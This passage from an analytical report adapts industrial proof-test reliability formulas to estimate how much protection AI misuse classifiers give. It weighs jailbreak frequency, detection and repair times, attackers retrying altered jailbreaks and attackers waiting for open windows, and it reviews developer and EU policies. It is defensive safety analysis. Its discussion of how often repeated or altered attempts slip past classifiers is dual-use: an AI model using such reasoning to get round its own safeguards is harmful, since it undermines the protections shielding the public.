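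The policy recommends that all leading developers have measures "for quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations", but does not define "quickly" in hours or days. It also calls for a strong case that attackers would struggle to get around these measures reliably and for long. That standard might allow a jailbreak that works for a day, but presumably not one that works for three months.

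The policy does commit Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a report, it will generally disclose noteworthy changes in a later one, so the public might not learn of a lapse in a classifier for months.

Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place and it had reassessed the model. Under the current policy, the company expects to meet its recommended standard for weapons but gives no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". It promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. Neither statement commits it to restricting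 a released model when a jailbreak remains unrepaired.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to begin preliminary mitigations once it has confirmed a jailbreak of the highest severity, which comes closer to a response time. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic uses ease of weaponisation and discoverability to judge how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem, and it could base response times for the other severity levels on these two criteria.

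Gleave and his co-author report that developers do not guarantee that they will act on a particular finding. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

Anthropic has, however, set deadlines for other companies to fix flaws that Claude models find in their software. For serious flaws reported from January 2027, vendors will have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). The period stays at seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

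Anthropic made the change because a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. The same probably applies to jailbreaks, at least those that automated search can find, which would argue for a fixed repair period for them too. But publishing a jailbreak would be a worse way to enforce that period, because the jailbreak would be immediately available to everyone the classifier was meant to stop.

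The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary EU code that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market. This resembles the safety case's policy of testing before release.

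The code also sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025). BCLP, another law firm, reports that developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The two-day period starts when the developer becomes aware of the disruption, as ALLAI notes, and also covers cases where the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was the cause.

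These are deadlines for reporting harm to the regulator, and a developer could meet them without repairing anything. They also start too late to limit the exposure window, because the jailbreak has already stayed open long enough for somebody to cause the harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway in what to report.

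## Calculating risk reduction from the maintenance interval

A developer that knows how often serious jailbreaks appear and how long each stays open can estimate the share of the year in which misusers can get past its classifier. If every harmful request succeeds during that time and none succeeds otherwise, that share is the classifier's PFD. The calculation is nearly the same as for a valve, but its assumptions are harder to defend for a classifier.

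### Adapting the proof-test formula

The formula below is an illustration borrowed from process safety, not an established way of rating classifiers, and its inputs are invented. There are five of them:

- μ is the number of serious jailbreaks that reach misusers each year.
- T is the time between the developer's checks for new jailbreaks.
- R is the repair time, from finding a jailbreak to deploying a fix.
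- c is the share of jailbreaks that the checks find, which corresponds to proof-test coverage.
- M is the time between clear-outs, when the developer closes everything the checks have missed, perhaps by replacing the classifier with a new design.

With all times in years, the share of time for which a jailbreak is open is

U ≈ μ[c(T/2 + R) + (1 − c)M/2]

A jailbreak that the checks can find appears, on average, halfway between two checks, so it stays open for T/2 before anyone notices it and for another R while the developer repairs it. A jailbreak that the checks miss stays open until the next clear-out, which is M/2 away on average. Green and Bell split the calculation for a valve in the same way. The formula slightly overstates U because it counts the time twice when two jailbreaks are open at once.

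Suppose that two serious jailbreaks appear each year and that the classifier stops everything else.

| Checks | Repair | Share found | Time between clear-outs | Days open a year | U | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 3 days | 100% | – | 36 | 0.099 | 10 |
| Daily | 1 day | 100% | – | 3 | 0.0082 | 122 |
| Daily | 1 day | 90% | 180 days | 21 | 0.057 | 18 |
| Continuous | Instant | 90% | 180 days | 18 | 0.049 | 20 |

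Speed matters a lot in the first two rows. A factor of 100 allows 3.65 days of open jailbreaks a year, or about 44 hours for each of the two jailbreaks. If the repair takes 16 hours, like most of Sangfor's retraining rounds, that leaves an average of 28 hours to notice the jailbreak, so the developer has to check at least every 56 hours. If the model stayed online during a repair as long as the 18 days between Fable 5's suspension and its return, the factor would be 10 even if the developer noticed each jailbreak immediately.

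The last two rows show that faster detection and repair can only help so much. When the checks miss one jailbreak in ten, missed jailbreaks account for 18 of the 21 days, so eliminating detection and repair delays raises the factor only from 18 to 20. To reach a factor of 100 with daily checks and one-day repairs, this developer would have to find more than 99.6% of jailbreaks, or run a clear-out every nine days.

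Piet and colleagues measured detection rates of 79% and 51% for active monitoring on two unfamiliar families of jailbreaks. Using these rates as c in the third row would give risk reduction factors of 9 and 4. These factors are probably too low, because a jailbreak that spreads gives the monitor more chances to detect it.

The clear-out is the least realistic part of the formula. A plant can replace a valve with a new one that it knows is sound, but a new classifier may share its predecessor's weaknesses and will have some of its own. If each missed jailbreak stayed open for 180 days, instead of an average of 90 days until the next clear-out, the factor in the third row would fall from 18 to 9.

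### The rate of new jailbreaks

The risk reduction factor is inversely proportional to μ, the rate of serious jailbreaks, which is very uncertain. With daily checks and one-day repairs that miss nothing, the factor falls from 122 at two serious jailbreaks a year to 20 at one a month. Two a year is below the range estimated from Fable 5's one reported bypass, but that bypass may not count towards μ because Anthropic classes it as minor.

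The example also assumes that the classifier stops every request that does not use an open jailbreak. If it misses a share ε of those requests, then

PFD = U + (1 − U)ε

An ε of 1% lowers the risk reduction factor from 122 to 55. Drift would raise ε between retrainings, as it did for the detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months.

Repairs that fail against variants of a jailbreak raise the effective value of μ. Suppose attackers get past a share q of repairs by altering the jailbreak, and each altered version needs its own repair, which fails equally often. Each original jailbreak then leads on average to 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) openings, so the effective rate is μ/(1 − q).

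| Share of repairs that attackers get around | Openings a year | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 122 |
| 50% | 4 | 61 |
| 80% | 10 | 24 |
| 90% | 20 | 12 |

A high q is plausible. The results of Peng and colleagues imply that about 2.4% of attacks with altered jailbreaks got past the fine-tuned classifier. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 29 attempts and a 90% chance in 95, which a program could make in minutes. These numbers overstate the danger, because real attempts are not independent and one harmful answer is much less than a jailbreak that works reliably. Still, they show why a fix that blocks nearly all variants in a test can be bypassed soon afterward.

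A developer could estimate q directly. After each repair, it could give the old jailbreak to a red team for a fixed time, say a day, and record how often the team gets through again.

### When attackers wait for an opening

The formula inherits the assumption that demands arise independently of the fault. That assumption fails once people hear that a jailbreak works, because some will have been waiting for one and others will switch from a competitor's model.

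Let misuse attempts be k times as frequent while a jailbreak is open. Out of every unit of time, attempts arrive at the ordinary rate for 1 − U and at k times that rate for U. The share that meets an open jailbreak is

PFD = kU/(1 − U + kU)

If F is the factor without this effect, the new factor is 1 + (F − 1)/k. The table applies this formula to three of the earlier examples.

| k | Checks every 30 days, 3-day repair | Daily checks, 1-day repair | Daily checks, 1-day repair, 10% missed |
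|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 122 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 25 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With k at 20, a factor of 100 would allow only about four and a half hours of open jailbreaks in a year, and a factor of 10 about two days. The factor of 7.0 is based on all attempts, including the extra ones that the jailbreak attracted. An analyst who multiplies the PFD by the ordinary number of attempts should instead use a factor of 1/(kU), which is 6.

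A single value of k is crude, because the number of people who know about a jailbreak grows while it stays open. Perhaps only the finder has it on the first day, but a month later it may have a long forum thread. A developer that repairs within a day therefore probably faces a much lower k than one that takes a month, and the gap between the first two columns may be wider than the table shows. Secrecy can also lower k. When k is large, halving it improves the factor almost as much as halving the time that jailbreaks stay open, which is a point in favour of the non-disclosure agreements in the biology bounties.

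Published risk models mostly leave out this dependence. The AI risk organisation SaferAI estimates cyber risk partly from the number of attackers and their chance of success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they do not model the link between the two, although more people would presumably try when success is more likely. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues is also equivalent to setting k = 1.

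A developer with stored traffic could estimate k after a repair by counting harmful requests per day before the jailbreak appeared and while it was open. The count would have to include the harmful requests that the classifier did not flag.

### Low-demand and high-demand operation

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 classify safety functions by how often they have to act. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the current IEC 61511 definitions. A function is in low-demand mode if it acts at most once a year, and in high-demand mode if it acts more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so a dangerous failure can lead straight to an accident.

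Engineers rate low-demand functions by PFDavg and continuous ones by the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). IEC 61511 allows either measure in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on which to choose. The choice matters because the implied accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by PFDavg under the first measure, but the function's failure rate under the second.

A short calculation shows why the measure has to change. The function in the earlier example has 0.014 dangerous undetected failures a year and is tested yearly. If no other layer protects the plant, each fault leads to a repair if a test comes first and an accident if a demand comes first. When demands arrive at random at a rate δ, the share of faults that the test finds first is (1 − e^(−δT))/(δT).

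| Demands a year | Faults that a test finds first | Accidents a year | Demand rate × PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 8% | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| 365 | 0.3% | 0.014 | 2.6 |

With one demand every ten years, yearly tests prevent nearly all the accidents that faults would otherwise cause, and the usual formula is accurate. With a demand every day, they prevent almost none, and the accident rate equals the failure rate, 0.014 a year. The usual formula then gives 2.6 accidents a year, which is impossible for a function that fails once in 71 years. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives a formula in which the rate of dangerous failures is an upper limit on the accident rate for a high-demand function.

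Testing could help only if it were much more frequent than the demands. Lundteigen and colleagues analyze a function that must open a valve when pressure builds up in a vessel upstream of a gas flare. To meet their target using PFDavg, the plant needs about 1.8 tests for every demand, or 3.6 tests a year for two demands a year and 36 for twenty. A target ten times stricter requires 36 to 359 tests a year at the same demand rates. They consider such schedules unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment.

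Plants with frequent demands rely on two other measures. The first is redundancy. For SIL 2, IEC 61511 requires a high-demand function, but not a low-demand one, to keep working after one hardware fault. The second is counting successful responses as tests, since a valve that closes in an emergency is not stuck at that time. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend combining this with regular proof tests. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* assumes that each demand tests the function and gives a single expression for average PFD at low and high demand rates.

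Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (*Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, 2015) simulated a system with two redundant components at a wide range of demand rates. The standard PFD formula came to greatly overstate the risk as demands grew more frequent, while the standard high-demand formula could understate it at intermediate rates. They also found that demands lowered the accident rate by exposing single faults before the second component failed. That benefit depends on the operator recording each demand and checking the components afterwards.

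A misuse classifier on a public AI system constantly receives harmful requests. Counting each block as a test does not work well, because a block shows only that the classifier can still detect jailbreaks it could already detect. The requests it fails to block are the useful ones, but they count as tests only if someone finds them when reviewing traffic.

Harmful answers can also far outnumber open jailbreaks. A valve that fails on demand causes an accident that everyone notices, and the plant then repairs it, so one fault leads to at most one accident. An open jailbreak doesn't alert the developer in this way, so hundreds of people could use the same one before the developer finds it.

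### Requests and attempts

The risk reduction calculated for a classifier depends heavily on what counts as a demand. If every harmful request counts, daily checks are far too infrequent to catch a failure before the next demand, as yearly tests are for a valve used every day. But a single answered request rarely amounts to an accident, because harms that develop slowly require many answers.

Clymer and colleagues count sustained attempts at misuse instead, which gives very different risk reduction factors for the same maintenance. Suppose that daily checks and one-day repairs miss nothing, and that two jailbreaks appear each year and stay open for a day and a half on average. Suppose also that attackers need only one answer and hear of each jailbreak as soon as it works, which is the most pessimistic assumption. An attempt that lasts L meets at least one open jailbreak with probability 1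 − e^(−μ(L + d)), where d is the average time a jailbreak stays open.

| Length of the attempt | Chance of meeting an open jailbreak | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4% | 73 |
| 14 days | 8% | 12 |
| 90 days | 39% | 2.5 |

For requests spread evenly over the year, the risk reduction factor is 122 in every row. But someone who needs only one answer and can wait three months has a good chance of getting it, even though a working jailbreak is available less than 1% of the time.

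Now suppose the 90-day project needs 15 answers and the attacker can use only three a day. Each jailbreak yields four or five answers before the fix, so the attacker needs four jailbreaks to appear during the project. The chance of that is about 0.2%, which is a risk reduction factor of more than 500. If the attacker could use all 15 answers in one afternoon, the factor would fall back to 2.5. The classifier and its maintenance are the same in both cases, and counting requests would not distinguish them.

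Attempts are therefore the better unit for a risk calculation, because an attempt resembles an initiating event in layer of protection analysis much more closely than a request does. However, developers see requests and can only guess which ones belong to the same attempt.

A hundred attempts a year would still put the classifier in high-demand mode under the IEC definitions, but that label doesn't help much here. HSE's rule is that tests should come before demands. The equivalent for a classifier is that checking and repairing it should take much less time than an attacker needs to collect enough answers.

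### Repair time in published risk models

Quantitative models of AI risk seldom include how long a safeguard stays broken. Murray and colleagues multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They estimate each factor without AI, then ask experts how it would change for an AI system with a given score on a hacking benchmark. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. A safeguard could lower several of these factors, but its downtime is not one of them.

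*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to three safety layers around a care robot. These are illustrative estimates based on published test results for similar components. Like a classifier's launch score, they describe protection at one moment.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current models share this limitation. They represent one likely attack against an assumed defence, although real attackers change tactics and defenders respond, sometimes within hours. Modelling the response is technically feasible, for instance by giving each part of the model a time index, but it adds parameters and uncertainty. The number of pairs of parameters that might depend on one another grows faster than the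 number of parameters, from 10 pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten.

The formula in this section has the same problem on a small scale. Including k and q, it has seven inputs, which form 21 pairs. At least two of those pairs matter, because k probably rises with the time a jailbreak stays open, and the jailbreaks that the checks miss may well be the ones skilled attackers keep to themselves, for which k would be low.

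Of these models, only the safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a repair time. Its one-month limit and daily patches are assumptions, not measurements.

Jackson and colleagues mention the less demanding alternative of keeping the model static and updating it often, but their workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. A developer that already logs its repairs would be better placed than most to do this, since it could put new values for T, R and c into a simple formula after every incident.

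### Four ways to credit maintenance

The simplest way to credit a maintained classifier is to use its average factor, as plants do. The best argument for this is that risk thresholds usually concern expected harm over a year, which calls for an average. An average also helps a developer decide where to spend money. In the first table, a developer whose daily checks miss one jailbreak in ten should improve detection before shortening repairs, and this holds over a wide range of values for μ. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that two risk models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which mitigation helps most.

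However, the average doesn't show that failures are concentrated in time, because one jailbreak defeats every copy of the classifier at once. For about four days a year, a classifier with a risk reduction factor of 100 gives no protection against people who have the jailbreak, though it protects everybody the rest of the time. The average is misleading unless attackers arrive at random, and they have good reason to attack while a jailbreak works.

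A worst-case credit treats the classifier as absent while a jailbreak is open, so the risk reduction factor is 1 for anyone who has the jailbreak. This suits deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Jackson and colleagues note that setting or enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing between mitigations. With a worst-case credit, the developer would have to show that its other safeguards, such as the model's own refusals, account bans and identity checks, can keep the risk tolerable until the jailbreak is fixed.

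If this rule applied all year, a well-maintained classifier would get no more credit than a neglected one. It would also prevent the release of any model that needs a classifier to be safe, which may be right for some models but is very strict as a general policy. The rule works better as a limit on single outages, like the nine-hour limit that the distillation column's operator had for restoring its safety function.

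Under a third approach, a credit expires unless the developer renews it. This comes closest to industrial practice, and Clymer and colleagues similarly describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification. The developer can use the formula to set the expiry date. If a thorough check finds nothing, the chance that a new jailbreak is open after time t is 1 − e^(−μt). With two serious jailbreaks a year, this chance reaches 1% after 1.8 days, when a credit of 100 would expire, and 10% after 19 days, when a credit of 10 would expire.

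A developer that misses an expiry date would need compensating measures, as a plant does when a proof test is late. The check also has to be able to fail, so rerunning last month's jailbreaks can't renew the credit. If the checks miss one jailbreak in ten and clear-outs come every 180 days, the average chance that a missed jailbreak is open is about 5% even on the day of a clean check, so the credit can be at most 20.

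The last option is to give no numerical credit. Jailbreaks resemble the systematic failures in IEC 61511, which have no calculable rate, and μ is uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend basing decisions on the exact numbers from their cyber models. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in poorly known inputs can reverse a model's conclusions, and that more detail can give a false sense of accuracy. A regulator could instead set requirements that it can verify, such as a maximum time between checks, a repair deadline and a tested procedure for switching the model off.

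Somebody has to choose the deadline, and without a calculation there is no reason to prefer two days to two weeks. Numbers also make mistakes easier to see. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction that it will increase tenfold. A compromise would be to use coarse bands, in which a classifier can only be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 1, 10 or 100. Jackson and colleagues describe one AI risk framework that already reports risk in bands and documents the assumptions behind them.

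The choice between these options should depend on the kind of harm. If a single answer can do serious damage, the classifier deserves little credit however it is calculated, because a patient attacker needs only one opening. For slow projects, a credit that expires and is given as a coarse band seems the most defensible. A factor of 10 is a sensible upper limit for now, the same cap that the looser form of layer of protection analysis places on a plant's ordinary control system. Even that is demanding if jailbreaks attract attackers. With k at 20 and two serious jailbreaks a year, the developer would have to find and fix each one within about a day.
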